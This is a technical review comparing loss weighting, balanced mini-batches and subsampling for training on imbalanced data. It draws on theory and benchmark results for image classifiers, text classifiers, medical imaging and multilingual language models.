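If two groups should count equally but appear in the data at 99 to 1, weighting gives the minority's squared gradient a coefficient of 0.25/0.01 = 25 and the majority's a coefficient of 0.25. Balanced sampling gives both a coefficient of 0.5. If the two gradients are equally long, the mean square is about 25 times as large under weighting. For CelebA's four groups, the same calculation gives a factor of 8.1. Near a minimum, where the mean gradient is close to zero, a loss-weighted CelebA batch would have to be about eight times as large as a balanced one to have equally little noise. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) separately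 derives the same result, that oversampling can have a much smaller update variance than weighting.

This advantage depends on the lengths of the gradients. In the 99:1 case, weighting is less noisy when the minority's gradients are less than about a tenth as long as the majority's, which can happen after a network has memorised the minority examples.

Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, treat the make-up of the batch as a separate choice from the loss. Suppose each batch contains a fixed share $b_g$ of group $g$, and loss weights correct for any mismatch with the target $a_g$. The batch gradient is then least noisy when

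$$b_g\propto a_g\,v_g$$

where $v_g$ measures how much gradients vary within the group. Equal shares are best only if the groups vary equally. In their tests, sampling by this rule helped in linear and logistic regression. It did not help a small network on handwritten digits, where the two groups had similar images and differed only in how many labels were wrong.

### How noise limits the learning rate

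An and colleagues show the effect of the noise in a model with one parameter, $\theta$. The minority's loss has its minimum at $\theta=1$ and is flat for $\theta\le0$. The majority's loss has its minimum at $\theta=-1$ and is flat for $\theta>0$, so only minority draws move the parameter near $\theta=1$. With learning rate $\eta$, each training step there multiplies the distance from $\theta=1$ by $1-\eta W$, where $W$ is 0 for a majority draw and the minority's loss weight for a minority draw.

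The minimum is stable if the average squared distance from it does not grow:

$$\mathbb E\big[(1-\eta W)^2\big]\le1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\eta\le\frac{2\,\mathbb E[W]}{\mathbb E[W^2]}$$

Let $a$ be the minority's target share and $f$ its share of the data. Both methods give $\mathbb E[W]=a$. Balanced sampling gives $\mathbb E[W^2]=a$, so the learning rate limit is $\eta\le2$ whatever the imbalance. Loss weighting gives $\mathbb E[W^2]=a^2/f$, so the limit is $\eta\le2f/a$. In the 99:1 case, the limit under loss weighting is 0.04 near the minority's minimum and 3.96 near the majority's. A learning rate between these values pushes training away from the minority's solution and lets it settle at the majority's.

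At $\eta=0.1$, for example, a minority draw has weight 50 and multiplies the distance from 1 by $1-5=-4$. Starting from $\theta=1.1$, three minority draws take the parameter to 0.6, then 2.6, then −5.4. From there, only majority draws move it, and they bring it to −1. Under balanced sampling, each minority draw would reduce the distance from 1 by a tenth.

A learning rate below this kind of limit may still be too high. In a second example, with V-shaped losses, An and colleagues gave the groups target shares of 40% and 60% but data shares of 90% and 10%. At $\eta=0.12$, weighted training started near the better minimum and ended at the worse one, while training with balanced sampling stayed near the better one. Their formulas, which approximate training by a continuous random process, imply that the weighted process is only about 22 times less likely to be at the barrier between the minima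 than at the better minimum, so it crosses easily. At $\eta=0.01$ the ratio is about $10^{16}$, so a crossing is very unlikely in any practical run.

These examples are one-dimensional with one draw per step, and the majority has little or no pull near the minority's minimum. Real networks have many parameters that all groups share, so 0.04 is not a recommended setting. In real networks too, though, a large weight on a rare example may make an otherwise safe learning rate too high.

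### Classification and regression tests

An and colleagues also trained small three-layer networks with Adam to predict which of a bank's clients would open a term deposit. In the data, 4,640 clients did and 36,548 did not. The team measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random client who opened a deposit above a random client who did not. The area averaged 0.952 with oversampling, 0.931 with loss weights and 0.928 with neither after five epochs.

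The regression task was to predict Californian house prices, using a dataset with 11,767 districts below \$200,000 and 1,726 above \$400,000. Oversampling reduced the reported error by 23% relative to unbalanced training. Loss weights reduced it by 10% to 13%, depending on the weight ratio. Both results are averages over ten runs.

The comparisons fit the theory but do not establish that well-tuned loss weights would do worse than resampling. An and colleagues do not describe tuning the learning rate separately for each method. If they oversampled the bank data by enlarging the dataset, five epochs also gave the resampled network about 1.8 times as many training steps as the reweighted one. They do not report error by group, so the tests do not show how much either method helped the minority.

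### Repetition and memorisation

Balanced batches make it easier to reach a minimum of the balanced loss, but an overparameterised network has many such minima, and the sampling method does not remove any. All 162,770 photographs can still appear in a batch, so the network has to fit every one. Idrissi and colleagues point out that a linear model trained on separable data still converges to the max-margin classifier. The difference in noise also fades as the network fits the data, because each group's gradient shrinks towards zero.

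Subsampling permanently removes majority examples, so the network never has to fit them. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balanced batches come close to this if training stops early, because the sampler has not yet drawn every majority example. They estimate that their best CelebA run, which they say stopped after three epochs, used 44% of the majority examples. But their formula gives 44% after one epoch and more than 80% after three. Both figures are far above the 2% of non-blond photographs that subsampling keeps.

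Balanced batches keep repeating the same 1,387 blond men, and 17 epochs show each of them about as often as 500 epochs of subsampled training. Repetition alone cannot be the problem, since Sagawa and colleagues' subsampled networks did well after 500 epochs. But those networks were trained without the large majority groups that make it easier to memorise the blond men than to stop relying on gender. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that this kind of overfitting causes the late collapse in worst-group accuracy that they saw with both class-balanced batches and class weights.

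When the minority is extremely small, balanced batches can hurt it. In *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, Yuan (2026) trained a ResNet-32 on a version of CIFAR-100 with 500 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. Class-balanced batches repeated each of those 5 images more than 4,000 times over 200 epochs.

| Sampling | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, classes with at most 20 images |
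|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.7% | 10.8% |
| Class-balanced | 34.0% | 9.2% |
| In proportion to the square root of class size | 38.1% | 10.9% |
| Gradual change from ordinary to balanced | 40.0% | 13.5% |

The gradual schedule beat ordinary sampling on the rare classes in all three seeds, but its overall lead across all classes was within the variation between seeds. At an imbalance of 50:1, class-balanced batches no longer hurt the rare classes, but they barely helped (14.1% against 13.9%). Yuan also calculates that balanced batches can make a rare class's gradient contribution about 470 times as noisy as it is in ordinary unweighted training. Because the comparison is with unweighted training, this does not contradict An and colleagues.

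### Upsampling and upweighting in language models

Developers of multilingual language models face the same choice on a larger scale. They can draw text in a rare language more often (upsampling) or multiply its loss by a larger weight (upweighting). A common rule for upsampling gives language $i$, with $n_i$ units of text, a share of the samples proportional to $n_i^{1/\tau}$. A *temperature* $\tau$ of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and a very high one makes the shares almost equal.

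*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that upsampling and upweighting are equivalent when every step uses the whole dataset, but that upweighting is noisier when steps use random samples. This difference in noise grows with the temperature. The proof assumes that gradients are equally large in every language, so it does not cover models that have already memorised the rare language.

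They compared upweighting and upsampling on machine translation, training on English–Romanian (600,000 examples) together with either English–Czech (56 million) or English–French (40 million). On the Czech and Romanian data, the variance of the gradient's length between batches was 2.25 with upweighting and 0.62 with upsampling. Upsampling converged faster at every temperature, but both methods reached the same validation loss given enough steps. In the French and Romanian runs, upsampling at temperatures of 3 and 5 overfitted Romanian before French had converged.

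Li and colleagues therefore proposed *Cooldown*, which starts at a temperature of 5 and later switches to 1. They tested it on language models trained on four languages, with these validation losses (lower is better):

| Sampling | English (2,733 billion tokens) | Italian (162 billion) | Chinese (39 billion) | Swahili (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 2.67 | 3.10 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
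| Temperature 5 | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Temperature 100, almost equal shares | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 3.01 |
| Cooldown | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.94 |
| DoReMi, which first trains small models to find the shares | 2.89 | 2.63 | 2.51 | 2.89 |

Upsampling greatly improved performance on Swahili but lowered accuracy somewhat on English. Cooldown made that drop smaller, though DoReMi did better on Chinese and Swahili. None of these language models used loss weights, so the direct evidence for upsampling over upweighting comes only from translation.

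Later work has focused on how many times a model can reuse scarce text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 language models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful data. When overfitting began depended on the number of repeats, regardless of the dataset size and sampling share that produced that number. Models could train on scarce text for 15 to 20 passes if it was mixed with fresh text, compared with the usual rule of about four when all the data repeats. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss.

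*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) likewise treats text from a common language as a way to curb overfitting when text from a rare language is repeated. This is a reason to keep common data, but it may not apply to datasets with a spurious attribute. Training on most CelebA photographs encourages a model to use gender to predict hair colour, whereas training on English text does not lead it to learn a rule that fails on Swahili.

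How far to upsample also depends on whose performance matters. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that upsampling helped rare languages but substantially hurt common ones, and the developers decided against it for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. For speech recognition in more than 1,600 languages, *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports the best results on its resource-based evaluation when every language had an equal share.

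### Learning rate, batch size and number of passes

Anyone who moves from balanced batches to loss weights should search lower learning rates. In An and colleagues' example, the limit falls by a factor equal to the minority's weight, which would be 29 for blond men. Larger batches recover much of the loss. Extending their calculation to the average of $B$ independent draws gives these limits near the minority's minimum in the 99:1 case:

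| Batch size $B$ | Highest stable learning rate, loss weighting | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Balanced batches also need careful tuning. Idrissi and colleagues' five best CelebA runs with group-balanced batches all used the lowest learning rate they tried, $10^{-5}$, and a fairly strong L2 penalty of 0.1. Those runs peaked after about 6 epochs on average, compared with 27 for subsampling.

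The number of passes over the minority is easy to calculate:

$$r=\frac{\text{minority's share of each batch}\times\text{total draws}}{\text{number of minority examples}}$$

On CelebA, balanced batches give $r=29$ per epoch. The limit of 15 to 20 from language models is not a rule for image classifiers, which often train for far longer, but $r$ shows how much more often a network sees the minority than the epoch count suggests. Shorter training and partial balancing both reduce $r$. If each group's share of the batch is proportional to the square root of its size, each blond man appears about 6 times per epoch instead of 29. Adding a loss weight of 4.8 would then give blond men the same influence as full balancing, with less noise than weighting alone, but it would also restore the pressure to memorise them.

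Cooldown and Yuan's gradual schedule both repeat examples less than constant balancing does, though they change the shares in opposite directions. Upsampling early worked better than upsampling late in Li and colleagues' translation runs, which had far more data and still benefited from faster convergence. Yuan did not test the reverse order.

Short trial runs can be misleading here. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that small experiments lead to the wrong choice of data mixture for a large language model if they repeat the scarce data less often than the full run will. If a trial has a tenth as many draws, using a tenth of the minority examples keeps $r$ the same.

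## Compare the options on shared benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues gave subsampling, balanced mini-batches and several other methods the same tuning budget on all four standard benchmarks. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the image datasets and a pretrained BERT on the text datasets. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, L2 penalty and batch size, and ran each combination five times. They chose the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

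One of the seven methods, Just Train Twice (JTT), needs no group labels for training. It trains a network briefly, then trains a second one on data in which the first network's mistakes appear many times over. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
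| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class-balanced batches | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Group-balanced batches | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
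| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling and group-balanced batches are effectively tied. Subsampling is ahead by 1.3 points on CelebA and 1.5 on Waterbirds, and behind by 0.7 and 0.2 on the text datasets. These differences are all within the variation between runs. The tie may not extend to loss weights, which Idrissi and colleagues did not test.

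Subsampling used much less compute. Its median epoch took 5 minutes, compared with 33 for group-balanced batches. It needed more epochs, but its total compute was still lower. On CelebA, 27 passes over 5,548 images come to about 150,000 images, while 6 passes over the full dataset come to almost a million.

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as group-balanced batches and slightly less than subsampling's 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word. To remove the correlation in those pairs, group subsampling discards 96% of the data, keeping 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can shift weight towards the rare groups only as far as their losses require. Its 78.0% on MultiNLI is close to Sagawa and colleagues' earlier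 result.

The result for group DRO on Waterbirds is less settled. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists it at 91.4%, the figure from Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, which would put group DRO ahead of subsampling.

Class subsampling did worse than class-balanced batches on every dataset, and on CivilComments it fell 10 points below ERM. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random discarding may leave too few examples of the worst group, but on CivilComments the smaller amount of data, or its effect on training, is a more likely cause. The smallest of the dataset's four groups consists of toxic comments, and toxic is the smaller class, so class subsampling keeps all 12,731 examples in that group. Class-balanced batches contain the same mix of groups on average, yet they reached 67.5%.

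### Why the tuned methods come out so close

These gaps are far smaller than those in networks trained to zero error, such as the wide CelebA networks whose worst-group error fell from over 60% with weights to 15.1% with subsampling. Much of the difference comes from tuning. On Waterbirds, the best run with group-balanced batches used the lowest learning rate tried ($10^{-5}$) and the strongest L2 penalty (1), and it stopped after 3 epochs. The best subsampled run used a learning rate ten times higher and a penalty a hundred times weaker, and it peaked after 175 epochs. The comparison therefore tested each method under conditions that suit it, which for balanced batches means conditions that prevent the network from fitting every training example.

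Selecting models by worst-group accuracy also helps every method, including ERM. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 41.1% of blond men correctly after ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% with the same architecture and no rebalancing. They searched 50 settings and up to 60 epochs for the model that did best on the worst validation group. When they selected by average accuracy instead, every method lost at least 10 points.

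Pretraining may explain some of the rest. LaBonte and colleagues point out that earlier work on model size mostly trained small networks from scratch or fitted linear models to pretrained features, whereas fine-tuning adapts a whole pretrained network. Pham and colleagues' results suggested that good pretrained features leave less for rebalancing to correct. But the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to separate the effect of pretraining from that of tuning.

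### The same benchmarks without early stopping

LaBonte and colleagues used standard settings and trained until the loss was close to zero, which took about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. They balanced classes rather than groups, and on CelebA and CivilComments, class-balanced batches and class weights both ended up no better than training without balancing.

On CelebA, class subsampling gave the best result, 74.1%. Idrissi and colleagues had found the opposite, with class-balanced batches 3 points ahead of class subsampling. The two papers used different networks, but training length could plausibly explain the reversal, since LaBonte and colleagues found that well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

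Hill and colleagues extended the comparison to group balancing and included loss weights, so theirs is a direct test of all three methods on the standard benchmarks. They trained a ResNet-50 or BERT with three random seeds and tracked worst-group test accuracy over the course of training:

| Dataset | Group-balanced batches | Group loss weights |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Collapse | Collapse |
| CivilComments | Collapse | Collapse |
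| MultiNLI | No collapse | Collapse |
| Waterbirds | No collapse | Mild decline |

They report no such decline for group subsampling. They attribute the MultiNLI collapse to loss weights that amplify noisy signals from the minority. On MultiNLI, an entailment with a negation gets 44 times the weight of one without. An and colleagues likewise found that weights make training noisier than balanced batches do.

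When Hill and colleagues balanced classes, the subsampled models consistently had the lowest average accuracy during training because they had less data. Someone who cares about both measures may therefore prefer a model that keeps all the data, if there are enough group labels to tune it well.

### Text classifiers when the correlation reverses

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods directly on other datasets, using text classifiers that learn to rely on where a text came from. If one hospital's notes mention drug abuse more often than another's, a model may use the hospital's writing style as a clue and fail when the proportions change.

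They sampled each dataset so that the label was positive for 20% of the texts with one attribute value and 80% of those with the other. They then tested on data with these proportions reversed. Each method had 16 random draws of settings, and they selected models by worst-group validation accuracy and repeated the best setting with five seeds. The model was BERT throughout. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed test data, in percent:

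| Task | Attribute | ERM | Upsampling | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes (SHAC) | Institution | 83 | 87 | 87 |
| Death in hospital (MIMIC-Location) | Admission route | 37 | 47 | 47 |
| Hate speech | Source of the text | 51 | 58 | 61 |
| Death in hospital (MIMIC-SubpopBench) | Patient's sex | 28 | 46 | 51 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | Fiction or not | 36 | 56 | 63 |
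| Toxicity (CivilComments) | Mention of Black identity | 51 | 67 | 72 |

Subsampling did at least as well as upsampling on all six tasks. Its leads of 7 points on MultiNLI and 5 on CivilComments exceed the variation between seeds, which was at most 3 points on those tasks. These models were tuned and stopped early, so this result favours subsampling more than the tie Idrissi and colleagues found.

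Tan and colleagues' design may have helped subsampling. Their four groups make up 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the training data, so subsampling them to equal size keeps 40% of the examples, compared with only 3.4% on CelebA. They also tested only one strength and direction of correlation, and they caution that results may differ if the direction is reversed.

Worst-group accuracy also doesn't capture a small drawback of subsampling. Tan and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each model ranks positive texts above negative ones. When they computed it within each source and averaged the results, subsampling scored 0.73 on the first three tasks, ERM 0.74 and upsampling 0.76. When they pooled the sources, subsampling scored 0.76 and ERM 0.69. Subsampling made the model much less dependent on the source but no better at ranking texts from the same source.

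Group DRO did no better than ERM in these tests, averaging 57% on the first three tasks and 38% on the others, probably because Tan and colleagues' objective takes the highest loss over sources rather than over combinations of source and label. A classifier that guesses the label from the source is right about 80% of the time in both sources, so neither source has a high loss for group DRO to reduce. The result is not evidence against group DRO with groups defined by label and attribute.

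### Very few minority examples

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for correcting image classifiers' reliance on spurious correlations when data are scarce and the correlation is very strong. Their baselines were group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which refits a network's last layer on a small group-balanced subsample. They did not compare subsampling with loss weighting for training a whole network.

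Methods that use explanations of a model's predictions generally beat both baselines. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered versions of training images to break the correlation, was the most consistent. If a minority group has only a handful of examples, creating new ones may therefore work better than any way of rebalancing the existing ones. Delzer and Bender also found that tuning was unreliable with so few minority examples in the validation set, which undermines the selection procedure behind Idrissi and colleagues' results.

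### Medical images

An extreme case of imbalance comes from Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*. They trained a network to outline parts of the heart in MRI scans, using 4,221 White subjects and 15 Black subjects. They measured the overlap with outlines drawn by experts, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Median overlap, White subjects | Median overlap, Black subjects | Gap |
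|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.050 |
| Balanced batches | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.003 |
| Loss weights | 0.891 | 0.831 | 0.059 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.028 |

Balanced batches almost closed the gap, while loss weights widened it and worsened results for both groups. The loss weights may have done badly partly because of how Lee and colleagues scaled them. They made the two group weights sum to 1, which gives each White subject a weight of 0.0035. The average weight over all subjects is then about 0.007, whereas ordinary training uses 1. Under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as cutting the learning rate by a factor of 140. Weights with an average of 1 would be a fairer test.

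The study did not test subsampling, which would have left 30 subjects. The benefit of balanced batches also did not appear in 84 patients from a London hospital, where ordinary training showed no significant gap (0.007) and balancing gave a slightly larger one (0.012).

For chest X-rays, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that replacing a network's final classifier with XGBoost, a decision-tree method, reduced disparities by sex, age and race. This matched or beat weighted sampling, adversarial training and data augmentation, with much less computation. The paper did not test subsampling either, so these medical studies do not show whether discarding images works better than weighting them.

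### Large language and vision-language models

Recent work on larger models tests one approach or the other, but not both:

- *STaR-DRO* (2026) adapts group DRO to language models of up to 70 billion parameters. On Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered validation loss relative to ordinary fine-tuning in all nine groups of one label set, and its average group loss was 34.4% below that of standard group DRO.
- *From Head to Tail* (2025) rebalances the training data of a vision-language model. A balanced 87% of the data gave better results than the full set on most of eleven benchmarks, but these measure general ability, not worst-group accuracy.
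- *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) adjusts the prompts of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its worst-group accuracy was comparable to that of group DRO, without labels for the spurious attribute.

None of these results compares discarding examples with weighting them. The nearest evidence comes from LaBonte and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy when the class-balancing method suited the dataset. With an unsuitable method or none, extra size either made no difference to that accuracy or lowered it. The choice of method may therefore still matter in larger models, but the networks tested were far smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model.

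### What the benchmarks cannot show

The test sets are often too small to resolve the differences between the best methods. CelebA's standard test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes accuracy on that group by 0.56 percentage points. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 2.7 points, twice the difference between group subsampling and group-balanced batches. On Waterbirds, each of the two smaller test groups has 642 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The standard deviations in Idrissi and colleagues' table do not include this uncertainty, because they measure only the variation between runs on the same test images. Testing both methods on the same images cancels some of the uncertainty, but a lead of a point or two is still weak evidence that one method is better.

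Four datasets are also too few to support a general ranking. Without MultiNLI, group DRO drops from first place to a tie for second. Waterbirds is artificial, and training on a subsample of just 224 images reaches 89.1% on it. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data fail to make good use of it, and they ask whether the benchmarks represent a real problem.

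Finally, the benchmarks assume that someone already knows which attribute is causing the failures. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model that seemed to perform differently for men and women. The model was using chest drains and ECG wires to predict disease, and these appeared at different rates in images of men and women. When researchers balanced the test data by these objects, performance was equal across the sexes. A team that defined its groups by sex could have equalised them and still left the model relying on drains and wires.

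## Decide how many examples to drop, and by which labels

Full group subsampling discards 97% of the CelebA photographs. Dropping fewer would leave some imbalance between groups. Subsampling can also balance classes instead of groups, which requires no attribute labels. How many examples to drop and which labels to use both depend on how much the discarded majority examples could have helped the model classify the minority.

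### The minority sets the limit

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, asked how well any training method can do when one class is rare. They measured excess error, which is the error on a balanced test set minus that of the best possible classifier. In their *label shift* setting, the classes differ in size during training, but each class looks the same in training and testing. An input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the density of each class has a slope of at most 1. They proved that for every method there is some pair of densities with an expected excess error of at least

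$$\frac{1}{600}\,n_{\min}^{-1/3}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. Even unlimited majority data would reveal only the majority's density. To classify a point, one has to know which class is denser there, and only minority examples carry information about the minority's density.

The exponent comes from how hard it is to detect small features of a density. In the hardest cases, the interval consists of $K$ cells, and in each cell the minority density has a bump with height of order $1/K$ and a matching dip, in an unknown order. Telling which side is higher takes about $K^2$ examples in the cell, but each cell contains only about $n_{\min}/K$. Once $K$ is larger than about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$, no method can reliably tell, and wrong guesses add error roughly equal to the height of the bumps.

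Subsampling reaches the same rate with a very simple classifier. The method discards majority examples until the classes are the same size, splits the interval into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins, and gives each bin the most common label among its remaining examples. Its excess error is at most a constant times $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$, so halving this bound takes eight times as many minority examples.

The theorem is about the rate, and its constants are loose. For 1,387 minority examples, the lower bound is 0.015 percentage points, so another method could beat subsampling by a large factor. The bound is also for the worst case over all densities of limited slope, and a method that exploits more structure can do better. In published results that Chatterji and colleagues collected, subsampling scored 84.6% on a class-imbalanced CIFAR-10, compared with 87.8% for the best method, and 53.1% on CIFAR-100,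 compared with 59.5%.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested whether trained networks also depend mainly on minority data. It used 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images, with 80% of them for training. The convolutional networks were trained with importance weights and early stopping. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cats brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both at the original 5:1 ratio raised accuracy by less than 2 points more than adding dogs alone.

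Adding dogs also makes the classes more equal, but better balance cannot be the whole explanation, because the gain was at least as large when the ratio stayed at 5:1. The vector-scaling loss and group DRO gave similar results. The experiment supports the idea that minority data are the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that subsampling makes the best use of them, because none of these networks were trained with subsampling.

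### Majority examples help when groups overlap

Majority data can be worth more when the groups differ in their inputs but follow the same labelling rule. Chatterji and colleagues measure how similar the inputs are by their *overlap* $v$. It is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any set of inputs. Groups with identical inputs have an overlap of 1, and groups with no inputs in common have an overlap of 0. With $n_{\mathrm{maj}}$ majority examples, the lower bound for any method becomes

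$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-v)+n_{\mathrm{maj}}\,v\big)^{1/3}}$$

so majority examples now count, in proportion to the overlap. The guarantee for subsampling is still of order $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$, because it has thrown those examples away. If $R=n_{\mathrm{maj}}/n_{\min}$ is the imbalance ratio, the gap between the two bounds is a constant times $(Rv+2)^{1/3}$:

| Imbalance ratio | Overlap 0 | Overlap 0.1 | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 1 |
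|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 10.0 |

For a ratio of 50 and an overlap of 0.5, the factor is 3, but this does not mean that subsampling triples the excess error. The unknown constant multiplies every entry, so only comparisons between entries are informative, and the true loss may be smaller than the gap between the bounds.

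Chatterji and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect enough overlap between groups for majority data to help. But the required overlap is about $1/R$, which is low when the imbalance is severe. At CelebA's largest ratio of 52, it is about 0.02. One can check a dataset by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The overlap is at most the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two groups, so if it misidentifies 1% of men and 1% of women, their overlap is at most 0.02.

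The majority photographs may still be useful when the overlap is small. The theorem assumes only that the labelling rule changes gradually from one input to the next, so an example is informative only about inputs close to it. The bound leaves out other structure that could make the photographs useful. For example, a pretrained network may represent hair colour in much the same way for men and women, in which case photographs of blond women could help it recognise blond men.

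### How a smaller majority changes the error

*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) derives formulas that show how dropping data both helps and hurts interpolating classifiers. In the model, each class is a Gaussian cloud in a space with far more dimensions than examples, and the class centres are perpendicular. The number $s_i$ measures how strongly the centre of class $i$ stands out from the noise.

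With two classes and no intercept, the max-margin classifier is then close to the sum of one class's examples minus the sum of the other's. The signal for class $y$ grows with its number of examples $N_y$, while both classes contribute noise. The error of class $y$ against class $k$ is approximately

$$Q\!\left(\frac{s_y\,N_y}{\sqrt{N_y+N_k}}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Majority examples add noise to the minority's score without adding any signal to it, so removing them lowers the minority's error.

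*Margin adjustment* deals with the same noise by requiring larger margins for the minority, much like the factors of Kini and colleagues. If it is well tuned, the error becomes

$$Q\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{s_y^2N_y}+\dfrac{1}{s_k^2N_k}}}\right)$$

which falls as either class grows, so dropping examples never helps. The formulas give these errors for 100 minority examples when both classes have a strength of 0.2:

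| Training | Majority examples | Error of the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 10,000 | 42% |
| Max-margin | 1,000 | 27% |
| Max-margin | 100 | 7.9% |
| Max-margin | 50 | 21% |
| Margin adjustment | 10,000 | 2.3% |

Subsampling removes most of the error, but well-tuned margin adjustment does better because it also uses the 9,900 examples that subsampling discards. Even with unlimited majority data, margin adjustment would still have an error of 2.3%, so the size of the minority limits it too.

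Equal numbers are best only if the classes are equally easy to recognise. For max-margin training, the formula implies that the worst-class error is lowest when $s_yN_y=s_kN_k$. If the minority's strength is 0.4 and the majority's is 0.2, keeping 200 majority examples gives an error of 1.0%, compared with 7.9% for exact balance. If the strengths are swapped, the best number is 50, which gives an error of 5.1%, again compared with 7.9%. So when the minority class is harder to recognise, it can be worth keeping fewer majority examples than minority ones.

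Learning an intercept can cause a separate problem. Mor and Carmon found that, in the limit of very many dimensions, a max-margin classifier with a learned intercept misclassifies every example of one class whenever the class sizes differ. Anyone who leaves the classes even slightly unbalanced should therefore check the decision threshold. Shifting it after training is one way to correct it.

These conclusions about dropping data come from the formulas. Their predictions closely matched simulations for the losses compared, but only partly matched the results of fine-tuning CLIP on imbalanced CIFAR-10. The model behind the formulas has imbalanced classes but no spurious attribute.

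### A bound that favours exact balance

Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, treat the imbalanced training data as coming from one population and the balanced test data as coming from another. For subsampling, they keep all $N_1$ minority examples and $K$ majority examples, $n=K+N_1$ in total. With high probability, the excess loss on the balanced population is at most

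$$4\mathcal R_n+12\,b\left|\frac{K}{n}-\frac12\right|+\frac{c\,b}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $b$ is the largest possible size of the loss, $c$ depends only on the required confidence, and $\mathcal R_n$ measures how well the model class can fit random noise in $n$ examples. Keeping more majority examples shrinks the outer terms. The middle term is zero when the numbers are equal and grows with the remaining imbalance, because all retained examples count equally in the loss.

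For simple models, $\mathcal R_n$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound is lowest at exact balance whenever it is small enough to be informative. With 1,000 minority examples, increasing the majority examples from 1,000 to 2,000 shrinks the outer terms by 18% but raises the middle term from zero to $2b$, already the maximum possible excess loss. The bound may exaggerate the harm of a small imbalance, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of trained models.

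Their guarantee for random oversampling, which repeats minority examples until the classes are equal, matches the one for subsampling up to logarithmic factors. They therefore recommend subsampling when computation is limited and oversampling when data are scarce. They advise against SMOTE, which creates synthetic minority examples between existing neighbours, unless there are few features. SMOTE's bound has an additional term of order $N_1^{-1/d}$ for $d$ features. With 1,000 minority examples and 10 features, $N_1^{-1/d}$ is still 0.5.

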